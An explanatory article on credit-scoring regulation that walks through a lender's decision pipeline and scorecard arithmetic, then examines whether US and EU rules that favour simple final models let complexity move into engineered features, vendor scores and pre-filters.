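# When regulators require simple credit models: does complexity move into features, vendor scores and filters?

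## How a lender reaches a decision, and what counts as a simple model

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, using records of how earlier borrowers behaved. Lenders use the estimate to decide whether to lend, how much and at what price. The traditional credit model is the scorecard, which adds up points for an applicant's characteristics, such as the age of their accounts or the share of their credit limit in use. Newer machine learning methods can pick up more complex patterns in the data. Lenders were using them on tens of thousands of applications a week by 2021, according to *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a report from the US nonprofit research centre FinRegLab.

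Lenders also face pressure to keep their models simple, because the law often requires them to explain refusals and supervisors expect to understand the models. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why logistic regression, the statistical method behind most scorecards, remains the industry standard. Auditors know how to read it, staff can monitor it one variable at a time, and a refused customer's score is a sum of separate effects.

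A lender's decision can still be complex even when its model is readable, because the model is only one step in the decision pipeline. The pipeline includes everything that happens between the raw data and the lender's yes or no.

### One application, step by step

When a homeowner applies for a line of credit secured by the house, the lender starts from raw data, the recorded facts before anyone transforms them. These include entries on the application form, single payments and balances, and enquiries by other lenders. Much of this data comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing records from many lenders. According to *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, the records behind a credit card decision typically include the signed application, proof of identity and evidence of financial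 capacity, which may be a bureau report or score.

Few of these facts enter a model unchanged. The lender or a supplier first turns them into engineered features, which are model inputs that a formula, a rule or another model computes from raw data. The ratio of debt to income is a simple example that takes one division. "Average months in file" and "percent of accounts never delinquent" take a few more steps.

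The lender may also buy a vendor score, a single number that the seller's own model produces to summarise the applicant. A lender can use several of these scores for one account. The FDIC's card-lending manual covers the general scores, FICO and VantageScore, and separate scores for bankruptcy, fraud, expected revenue and the likelihood that a customer will respond to an offer.

Some applicants never reach the main model because a pre-filter, a rule or model applied beforehand, removes them or routes them elsewhere. For example, a fraud check may end an application, or a thin credit file may send it down another path. Routing is common, and FinRegLab describes how lenders often keep several scorecards, each for a group such as people with little credit history or people with a damaged one.

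The final model is the last statistical model in the pipeline and usually the one that validators and supervisors see. It produces a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off, though staff may override the result. An applicant who is rejected or offered worse terms receives reason codes, a short list of the main reasons for the decision.

In simplified form, a lender starts with raw data, which is turned into engineered features and vendor scores. Applications then go through pre-filters, the final model and a cut-off, which lead to a decision and reason codes. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), each bank chooses when and where to use scores in its process and how much weight to give them. The same vendor score can therefore serve as a pre-filter, an input to the final model, or both.

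### From regression to points

Logistic regression estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay. It does so through the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), because the logarithm of the odds can take any value and so can equal a plain weighted sum:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is an input, and each β is a coefficient that the method fits to past loans. If one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the log-odds change by that input's coefficient.

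To make a scorecard, the analyst usually cuts each input into bands and replaces the raw value with the band's "weight of evidence". To calculate this, the analyst divides the share of all good borrowers who fall in the band by the share of all bad borrowers who do, then takes the logarithm. The result is positive when the band contains a larger share of the good borrowers than of the bad ones. The regression uses these numbers as inputs, and multiplying each one by its coefficient and a scaling factor gives the band's points.

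Bücker and colleagues published a complete card of this kind, with 16 characteristics. They built it from 10,459 home-equity credit records that FICO, the scoring company, had released for a public competition on explainable machine learning. A "bad" borrower there is one who fell more than 90 days behind within two years. Three of the characteristics look like this:

| Characteristic | Band | Share who fell behind | Points |
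|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | up to 67.1 | 78% | −11 |
| | 67.1 to 72.6 | 58% | −2 |
| | 72.6 to 81.3 | 39% | 5 |
| | above 81.3 | 19% | 14 |
| Average age of accounts, in months | up to 59.3 | 71% | −13 |
| | 59.3 to 80.4 | 52% | 0 |
| | above 80.4 | 40% | 8 |
| Card and other revolving balances, as % of limits | above 59.4 | 78% | −13 |
| | 26.3 to 59.4 | 59% | −3 |
| | up to 26.3 | 35% | 8 |

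The scale is a convention. Here a score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. The scaling factor is therefore 20 / ln 2, or about 28.85, and the score is 387.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds).

The card's 14 points for the top band of the external risk estimate are calculated from the share of borrowers in that band who fell behind. That share was 19%, against 52% overall, so the band's weight of evidence is ln(0.81/0.19) − ln(0.48/0.52), or about 1.53. With a coefficient of 0.32, the points are 28.85 × 0.32 × 1.53, or about 14. The same coefficient reproduces the other three values for that characteristic.

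Suppose our homeowner has an external estimate of 75, accounts that average 50 months, and balances at 70% of the limits, and that the points for the other thirteen characteristics cancel out. Every applicant starts with 385 points, so the homeowner's total is 385 + 5 − 13 − 13 = 364. That corresponds to odds of about 0.45 and a 69% chance of falling behind. Paying the balances down below 26.3% of the limits would add 21 points and lower the risk to about 52%, the average in these data.

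The reasons for a refusal come from the same arithmetic. Bücker and colleagues compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average in the training sample. Those averages are close to zero on this card, so the reasons would be young accounts and high balances. FinRegLab also describes comparing the points on each characteristic with the maximum available. By that method the external estimate becomes a reason too, because it is nine points below the maximum, although it is better than average. The reasons therefore depend partly on which comparison is used, a choice made outside the model, even when the card is fully open.

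Half of the borrowers in this sample fell behind, far more than a normal lender would tolerate. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) used the same records in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* and explain that the rate is so high because someone had already screened the population for people at risk of default. The screening rule did not come with the data, so users of one of the best-known datasets for testing readable credit models cannot inspect the filter that produced it.

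### Three things people mean by "simple"

A scorecard is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that a person can understand it by reading the model itself, without a separate explanation tool. The opposite is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses that term both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret, so even a three-line formula can be a black box if it is secret.

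Lenders who want to use a complex model can pair it with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards to account for the model's output. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. According to FinRegLab's summary, defenders reply that complex models can predict better, and that supposedly interpretable models can also become too large for people to follow, such as a decision tree with a hundred layers.

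That reply works because "simple" has more than one meaning, and rules and writers often slide between them.

A model can be called simple because it has **few parameters**. A logistic regression may have up to a hundred, by FinRegLab's estimate, and a neural network with hundreds of hidden nodes may have tens of thousands. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a related test, simulatability, which a model passes if a person could take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A compact neural network might pass this test when a very long list of rules fails.

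A model can count as simple because its form is readable. In an additive model, each input contributes its own amount, so a reader can examine one without the rest. In a monotone model, predicted risk moves in only one direction as an input rises. A sparse model ignores most of the available inputs. A model with a readable form need not be small. The lending model of Chen and colleagues combines small sub-models into an overall score and resembles a two-layer neural network, yet a user can follow all of it. To keep predicted risk monotone in the external risk estimate, they define overlapping bands (below 81, 76, 71 and 64) and allow only non-negative risk points for each. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls into all four bands and receives the points for each, so a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk.

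Analysts sometimes merge a variable's bands by hand so that the default rate rises or falls steadily across them. Bücker and colleagues merged two bands for the time since an applicant's last missed payment because the default rate did not follow a steady trend, as the competition required.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each "input, parameter, and calculation" has an intuitive explanation. He points out that a model with heavily engineered or anonymous features fails this test, even if its equation is simple. Linear models often need such features to predict as well as neural networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. A lender that uses a linear model for its readable equation may therefore end up with inputs that are hard to interpret.

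Later work has not always kept this demand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a January 2026 comparison of methods, still sorts models by Lipton's notions but requires only that components "can be analyzed independently". This test is weaker because a weighted sum of meaningless inputs can pass it.

The external risk estimate on the card above illustrates the difference. The data dictionary, as reproduced in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023), describes this input as a consolidated version of risk markers and gives no formula. It was the most important input in the boosted-tree model that Bücker and colleagues built for comparison. On a much shorter card for the same data, from *FasterRisk* (2022), a method for producing small integer scorecards, an applicant gets two risk points for an estimate of 78 or less and two more for 70 or less. A reader can see from the card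 how the estimate affects the total, but not what went into the estimate.

### Forty-two inputs in plain sight

A model can also be hard to understand even when every part of it is visible. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, August 2026) starts from a classifier that consists of a single equation, which multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a fitted power. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so its form is about as simple as that of logistic regression. When trained on consumer loans, the classifier became a product of 42 inputs.

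The researchers then simplified the equation in stages and tested each version as a classifier. They measured how well each version ranked defaulters above other borrowers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking would score about 0.10 on these loans. The full equation scored 0.886. Dropping the weakest inputs, which left seven in the example they print, barely lowered the score, to 0.885. Keeping only the direction of each input's effect, not its strength, lowered it to 0.642. Turning each input into a yes-or-no condition worth a few points lowered it to 0.329, and just counting the conditions met lowered it to 0.300.

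These figures do not show that scorecards predict badly. The researchers split every input at its median to isolate how much that one step hurts prediction. Bücker and colleagues chose their bands with care and predicted almost as well as the best machine learning models they tried. The loan data are also odd for this use, because inputs such as interest received and the size of the last payment exist only after the lender has paid out.

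Lumadjeng and colleagues also asked 36 people to judge the shortened versions. In every format, nearly everyone could tell whether a stated condition raised or lowered the prediction, and they found the rules and points easier than the equation. Respondents from finance and risk mostly preferred the rule in words (57% of their choices), while AI researchers mostly preferred the points-based forms (72%). Nobody was asked to read the 42-input version, so the claim that it is too long rests on the researchers' judgement and on how long the equation looks.

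In their credit card fraud data, three of the 30 inputs were enough to keep almost all of the performance (0.675 against 0.677). A three-term formula is short, and a reader can see its form. But the inputs are anonymised principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original variables with the names removed, so the reader can't tell what a high value of any of them means.

### Moving complexity and concealing it

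A final model can thus be short, additive and monotone even if much of the work of assessing an applicant happens before it runs. When law or supervision pushes lenders towards a readable final model, does the whole pipeline become simpler, or does the work the model used to do move into features, vendor scores and pre-filters?

Where complexity sits is a separate question from whether anyone put it there to hide it. The second question needs different evidence, such as a lender withholding a step from its supervisor or choosing a design because no one would examine it. Bücker and colleagues published a scorecard that performed nearly as well as their machine learning models, which took the data without further preparation. They credit the scorecard's performance partly to "thorough manual data preparation", in which algorithms proposed the bands and an analyst corrected them. Some of the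 pattern-finding that a boosted-tree model does internally had moved into the bands, but the researchers printed every band in an appendix.

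## What the rules demand, and which parts of the pipeline they reach

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires lenders to use an inherently interpretable credit model. A lender may put a neural network at the end of its pipeline if the lender can give refused applicants specific reasons and, if it is a bank, show supervisors that it understands and tests the model. Those duties are easier to meet with a scorecard, so the rules still push lenders towards simple models.

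In *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common standards for bank supervision, comes closest to ordering banks to use simple models. It recommends that banks "avoid unnecessary complexity in the modelling approach" unless the complexity brings "a significant improvement in the predictive capacities". A very complex model meets this standard if it predicts much better than a simple one. The recommendation covers only the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold.

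### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, much of the pressure to use simple credit models comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending and entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, explains the rules on notifying applicants in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

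The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repayment. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

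Lenders also have some freedom in how they choose which factors to list. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. Comparing with the maximum available points, which added a third reason to our homeowner's notice, would have to meet that condition.

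With a scorecard, either comparison is simple subtraction. A lender with a boosted-tree model first needs to use a post-hoc explanation to divide the score among the inputs, which the commentary does not forbid.

The duty is largely limited to naming the factor. If a lender computes an input with a long formula or a separate model, it must describe the input accurately, but nothing in the commentary requires it to disclose the formula. An applicant can understand "average months in file" but would learn much less from a factor such as "cash-flow stability index", although a notice that listed the index might fail the requirement to be specific.

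The rules cover pre-filters more clearly. If something in the applicant's record, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that specific factor. When a lender combines a score with a staff review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If our homeowner passed the scorecard and an underwriter then refused the loan, the notice would have to list what the underwriter looked at, even if the scorecard had used the same facts. If the score fell into a grey band and the underwriter then refused the loan, the reasons would have to come from both stages.

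A lender cannot avoid these duties by moving a check earlier. If a consumer asks in advance whether they would qualify, and the lender evaluates their information and says no, the CFPB treats the answer as a refusal. If a lender routes an applicant with a thin credit file to a second scorecard and refuses them based on it, the reasons must relate to the factors on that scorecard. How the duties apply to the routing itself is less clear, because the commentary does not mention that step.

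### One step inside a bought score

Regulation B does not allow a lender to tell applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice when a refusal is based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau file. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The list is generally limited to four factors, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them.

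This gives applicants a limited view of a vendor score. They might learn that high card balances lowered the score, but not how much weight the seller's model gives to balances. The CFPB also says that disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the lender's duty to explain its own decision. That distinction matters most when a vendor score is one of many inputs to the final model, like the external risk estimate on the homeowner's card.

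The FCRA notice also depends on where the data came from. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a borrower refused after a rental history check has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. A lender that computes a similar feature from its own records does not have to give that notice, though it must still give reasons under ECOA.

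### Guidance that reached further, and its withdrawal

For a few years the CFPB tried to settle what these duties mean for complex models. In May 2022 it issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, which confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms, and that an opaque model did not excuse them.

A second circular, released in September 2023, went further on engineered features. In one example from the version printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), a model rejects an applicant because of their profession. The bureau thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession indicated future income. In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might need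 to name the type of shop or the goods bought. Under this reading, a lender could not use a broad, familiar label to describe an unusual input.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, acting director Russell Vought wrote that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

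The legal effect is limited because the circulars explained how the bureau read existing law and created no new duties. The statute, Regulation B and the commentary still require accurate and specific reasons, and other federal agencies and state authorities also enforce consumer finance law. But lenders no longer have a federal regulator's worked examples of when a feature's label is too vague, which is where the commentary gives the least guidance.

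A final rule of 22 April 2026 amended Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, as the Government Accountability Office told Congress in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). None of these changes altered the duty to give reasons.

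The effects test allowed a challenge to a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately shut out a protected group, unless the lender could justify the practice. It still matters to the question of complexity because it was based on outcomes, so it could be used against a feature, a vendor score or a filter without anyone having to read the model. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

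Colorado's amended AI law, by contrast, will require banks from 1 January 2027 to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of data reaches further back into the pipeline than a list of four reasons, but it may still show customers little about how the lender used the data.

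### The 2026 guidance on model risk

US bank supervisors also want banks to control the risk of losses and bad decisions from faulty or misused models. From 2011 the main guidance on this was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance gives banks a practical reason to prefer simple models. Complexity raises what the agencies call a model's inherent risk, and they expect more rigorous testing of models that are complex or important to the business. But the agencies do not rule out models that nobody can read directly. When a reviewer cannot usefully assess a model's theoretical construction, the agencies suggest using "interpretability measures" or comparing the model with others.

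The definition of a model determines which steps of the pipeline the guidance covers. SR 11-7 defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach". SR 26-2 changes this to a "complex quantitative method" and requires that it apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules with no such theory behind their design or use.

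The steps of the homeowner's application fall on different sides of that line:

- **The debt-to-income ratio** is simple arithmetic, so it is not a model. It becomes relevant when it enters one, because the agencies expect developers to assess the quality and relevance of a model's inputs.
- **An automatic refusal after bankruptcy** is a deterministic rule. It is outside the definition if the bank adopted it as a matter of policy. If an analyst chose the rule by fitting it to past defaults, a statistical theory arguably underpins its design and the exclusion no longer applies.
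- **A fraud score** from a statistical model is inside, provided that it counts as complex.
- **The scorecard** is plainly statistical. Whether a card with 16 characteristics is "complex" is left open, so a bank could argue that its simplest final model needs no model-risk review at all.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks in several steps. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and expect banks to work out suitable controls themselves. Other machine learning methods remain within the guidance. Suppose a bank uses a language model to derive a measure of income stability from an applicant's bank statements, then uses that measure in a logistic regression. The regression may come under SR 26-2, while the language model, which performs the more complex step, does not.

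The rules cover vendor scores, which banks may struggle to examine. The agencies acknowledge that a seller may withhold its code, data or method. They still describe sound practice as understanding the model's design and the data behind it, and continuing to check its accuracy against real outcomes. The last check is the easiest for a bank to do without the seller's help, but it shows only whether the score predicts outcomes accurately.

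In one passage, the agencies advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including how models depend on each other or share data and assumptions. A reviewer who followed this advice could trace a vendor score through a filter and into the final model.

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and for smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk.

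The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In its *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, the OCC also announced that it plans to request information on banks' use of AI. State regulators have since given banks a clearer view of how examiners may assess AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). PYMNTS also reported that by November the OCC was giving federal examiners their own framework. Even so, large US banks are under less formal pressure to keep their models simple than they were before April 2026.

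### Europe's test of justified complexity

European supervisors ask more directly whether a model needs to be complex. Their expectations apply to internal ratings-based (IRB) models, which banks use, with supervisory permission, to calculate the capital they must hold against loans. These models group borrowers by risk and produce an estimate for each group, such as a probability of default. EU law requires these estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", and this requirement is binding, unlike the recommendations of the European Banking Authority (EBA).

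Rules for capital models also affect lending decisions. A bank's internal ratings must play an essential role in its credit approvals, so the bank cannot easily show its supervisor a readable model while its loan officers use a quite different one.

The EBA's 2021 *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* warned that banks could end up with black boxes if their managers did not understand the models. The 2023 follow-up made the general advice against complexity more specific. It said banks should avoid using too many inputs, or inputs that add no significant predictive information. They should not use unstructured data, such as free text, if conventional data predicts about as well, and they should choose a simple method over a complex one if the results are similar.

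The first two recommendations concern inputs, so the advice applies to engineered features. The EBA also wants banks to check that each input has a sensible economic relationship with risk. If a non-financial variable predicts default, the bank should find out why and consider whether a financial variable would work as well. This comes close to Lipton's demand that every input have an intuitive meaning.

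The EBA's full set of recommendations applies when a bank uses machine learning to rank borrowers or estimate their risk, including in a sub-module that feeds a simpler model. When machine learning prepares data for another model, the EBA asks only for clear rules, documentation and suitable checks. The expectations for the same technique can therefore differ depending on how the bank classifies the step.

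The two categories can be hard to separate. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, an industry reply to the EBA, describes a machine learning sub-model that assesses the text of annual reports within a rating method for large companies. As a sub-model, it would come under the full recommendations, but a bank could argue for the lighter treatment by describing the result as a transformed input. The same reply reports that firms often use machine learning to choose a model's variables, a step that is not visible in the final equation.

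The EBA asked for extra care over data quality to avoid cases in which one model uses a machine learning score as an input, because that could create feedback loops. This warning does not ban the practice.

Banks told the EBA that they usually explain machine learning models with post-hoc methods, most often Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one contributes. The consultation drew only 14 responses, and the agency cautioned that experience was still at an early stage, so the answers are weak evidence of how common these designs are across Europe.

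Supervisors have since adopted a similar test. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, announced in a press release (ECB, 2025) that its revised guide to internal models clarified the use of machine learning. The guide is meant to ensure that such models are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). A later update kept those expectations, as the consultancy Management Solutions reports in *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

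The rules on changing a model reach further into the pipeline. A bank needs supervisory approval for a significant change in how its rating system ranks borrowers, and it may not split the change into smaller ones to avoid this. Because approval depends on the effect on the ranking, a new feature can require it even if the final equation keeps the same form.

### New European duties towards borrowers

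The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk. This covers vendor scores as well as lenders' own models. But the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, as the leasing trade body Leaseurope notes. A fraud filter can therefore stop an application without counting as high-risk, even if it is more complex than the credit model that comes after it.

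Companies must document high-risk systems, arrange human oversight and make the output clear enough for users to interpret. They do not have to use a readable model. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems in use before that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

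Lenders' incentives depend partly on whether the simplest credit models count as AI. During the negotiations, the EBA noted that the definition EU governments proposed was narrow enough to exclude simple models. The final Act excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. If authorities read the definition narrowly, a lender could avoid the high-risk duties by keeping its scorecard simple, and those duties wouldn't cover its hand-written filters either. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

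The new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a more direct right. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. Member states were to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. An explanation of the logic should tell applicants more than a US notice, which may name a factor without explaining how it worked against them. The right covers the whole assessment, so a lender would find it hard to argue that it need only explain the final equation.

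The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks, or sensitive personal data such as health information, to assess creditworthiness. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice has added protection under data protection law for people scored by outside companies.

### Coverage of the pipeline

All of these rules can reach the final model, and most reach vendor scores in some form. They cover engineered features less well, because they mostly require lenders to name, document or check inputs and seldom require that a person be able to understand how the lender computed them. Coverage of pre-filters varies by type. When a filter refuses an applicant under a fixed rule, the lender must give a reason under Regulation B, but the filter may fall outside both SR 26-2 and the AI Act. The table follows the wording of the rules, and supervisors may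 look at more or less in practice.

| Rule | Engineered features | Vendor scores | Pre-filters | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Partly: the lender must name the factor, but need not give the formula | Partly: the score's key factors alone are not enough | Yes, if they refuse applicants; routing is unclear | Yes: principal reasons |
| FCRA | Only when the data come from a consumer report | Yes: the score and its key factors | Only when they use a consumer report | Only when it uses a consumer report |
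| SR 26-2 (guidance) | As inputs to a model; simple arithmetic alone is outside | Yes, even if the seller withholds details | Statistical models yes, fixed rules no | Yes, if "complex" and not generative or agentic AI |
| EBA recommendations for capital models | Partly: lighter duties for data preparation | Partly: checks on outside data and a warning about stacked scores | No specific provision | Yes, if it uses machine learning |
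| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | As part of a high-risk system | Yes, if AI produces them | Fraud detection and hand-written rules are outside | Yes, if it counts as AI |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes: limits on data, and an explanation of the logic | Yes, as part of the assessment | Only if they assess creditworthiness | Yes, if automated |

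## Why limiting the form of a model need not limit its complexity

The rules on credit models apply more reliably to the final model than to its inputs. This matters because a lender that can choose its own features can use the output of any black-box model, however large, as the only input to a logistic regression.

### A one-feature copy of any model

Suppose a lender has a black box that takes everything in an applicant's file, x, and returns a probability of default, p(x). (The homeowner's scorecard predicted repayment. Here a higher p means more risk.) The lender defines one engineered feature, the log-odds of the black box's output:

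z = ln(p(x) / (1 − p(x)))

It then makes z the only input to a logistic regression, which produces the final probability of default, q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = β₀ + β₁z

With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the right-hand side is z. The log-odds of q equal the log-odds of p(x), so q = p(x) for every applicant.

An applicant with a predicted default risk of 8% has default odds of 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087, and a z of about −2.44. The regression converts z back into a probability of 0.087/1.087, or 8%. On the scale of the homeowner's card, the applicant would score about 458.

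The lender can estimate the coefficients from past loans instead of setting them by hand. If the black box is well calibrated, so that 8% of the applicants it rates at an 8% risk of default do default, a regression fitted to enough loans will have an intercept close to 0 and a slope close to 1. If the black box is overconfident, the fitted slope will be below 1, which corrects the probabilities but leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged.

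This regression passes most of the usual tests of simplicity. It has two parameters, and it is additive, monotone and sparse. But it is not decomposable, because nobody can explain what z means without explaining the black box.

A validator would probably notice a scorecard with one strange input, but the lender can make the copy look more ordinary. It could use fourteen familiar characteristics with sensible coefficients, then add a fifteenth feature equal to z minus the weighted sum of the other fourteen. The scorecard would again copy the black box exactly. Less contrived methods can also move a complex model's patterns into features, and they need not copy the whole model.

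Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, makes the same argument about marketing. Zhang asks how much profit a firm loses if it must choose which customers get a promotion using a rule that fits in one sentence. A firm could meet that requirement by estimating each customer's response with a black box and using the rule "target the customer if the estimate is above the threshold". Zhang excludes such estimates as features because the process that produces them is opaque, and assumes that every column of the firm's data is already comprehensible. A regulator who limits only the final model still allows these features.

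### What would make the limit bind

One remedy is a **fixed list of features**. Suppose that 50% of borrowers with both young accounts and high balances default, compared with 10% of those with only one or neither. A logistic regression with one yes-or-no input for each condition can't represent this. If it predicts 10% for borrowers with one or neither, it must also predict 10% for those with both, because it can only add the two effects and both are zero. Adding a third feature, "young accounts and high balances", would let the model match both rates. A fixed list prevents the lender from adding it, so the limit on form restricts what the model can represent.

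A **cap on the raw fields behind each feature** is more flexible. If each feature may use only one field, the model is a sum of separate curves that a reviewer can plot. If each may use two, the model can include interactions between pairs of fields but not among three or more. The regulator would also need to limit the number of features, since 100 fields make 4,950 pairs. A cap can also exclude features that are easy to understand, such as an average balance over 24 months, which uses 24 fields. And if the regulator counts a vendor score as one raw field, the model can still contain a black box.

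Requiring **monotonicity in the raw data** would rule out any black box in which, say, an extra missed payment sometimes lowers the predicted risk. Requiring it only in the model's direct inputs would have no effect, because a regression on z is always monotone in z. But even when the requirement covers the whole pipeline, a lender can train hundreds of decision trees that together satisfy it, then compress them into z. The requirement therefore prevents some objectionable behaviour without making the pipeline small or readable.

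Theory gives a good reason to care about a model's form once its inputs are settled. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares models by how much computation is needed to answer questions about why they classified a particular case as they did. It proves that, under standard assumptions including P ≠ NP, these questions are strictly easier to answer for linear models and decision trees than for neural networks. However, the questions concern the model's own inputs. In the one-feature regression, it is easy to work out how far z must fall for an applicant to be approved, but working out which changes in payments or balances would lower z is as hard as it was for the black box.

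### A regulator who can see only a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) offers the best-developed theory of when to ban complex models. In its setup, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator overseeing it may also want smaller gaps between groups of applicants, or fewer loans that will go bad in a recession. The lender's model is too large for the regulator to take in, so the regulator sees only a summary of it, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables.

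The regulator can either ban complex models or allow any model and set the coefficients that must appear in its summary. A ban forces the lender to use a linear model with a few variables, which the regulator can understand and control completely. If the regulator only sets the summary coefficients, the lender will comply on the summarised part of the model and choose the rest freely.

Let f be the most accurate model and g the model the regulator would ideally choose. When the two sides disagree about the predictions themselves, allowing complex models with an audit is better for the regulator exactly when

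min avg (f − g − summary)² < min avg (g − simple model)²

Each side is an average over applicants, using the best-fitting coefficients for the summary (left) or the simple model (right). The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit does not capture. The right side is what the regulator loses by restricting its own ideal model to a few variables. A ban is therefore inefficient when good predictions need a complex model and the disagreement is either limited or easy to summarise. It can be the better choice when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when a simple model is nearly as good as a complex one.

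Sometimes the two sides agree on every borrower's risk but care about different groups of borrowers. A sufficiently flexible model can be accurate for all of them, which leaves the two sides nothing to disagree about. A ban on such models creates a conflict, because a short model has to be less accurate for some borrowers and each side would choose different ones.

The theory also implies that regulators should audit a model using the variables that best explain the disagreement, rather than those that best explain its predictions overall. Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with past defaults and home-equity credit lines like our homeowner's. Suppose that having such a line is a sign of a good borrower in normal times but of a risky one in a downturn. A regulator worried about downturns should look at how the model treats the credit line. The regulator would learn little from a summary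 of how it treats past defaults, since nobody disagrees about those.

### Results on 300,000 credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within two years, and held back a fifth of the files for testing. The complex model was a set of boosted trees, and the simple model was a linear regression on five variables. Each audit summary also used five variables. In the first test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other borrowers, with minority status inferred from names and addresses. The approval gap below assumes the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

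| Policy | Prediction error (mean squared) | Approval gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no constraint | 0.0934 | 4.55 |
| Five-variable model, lender's choice | 0.1103 | 1.79 |
| Five-variable model, regulator's choice | 0.1142 | 1.00 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.1025 | 0.87 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | 0.1031 | 0.04 |

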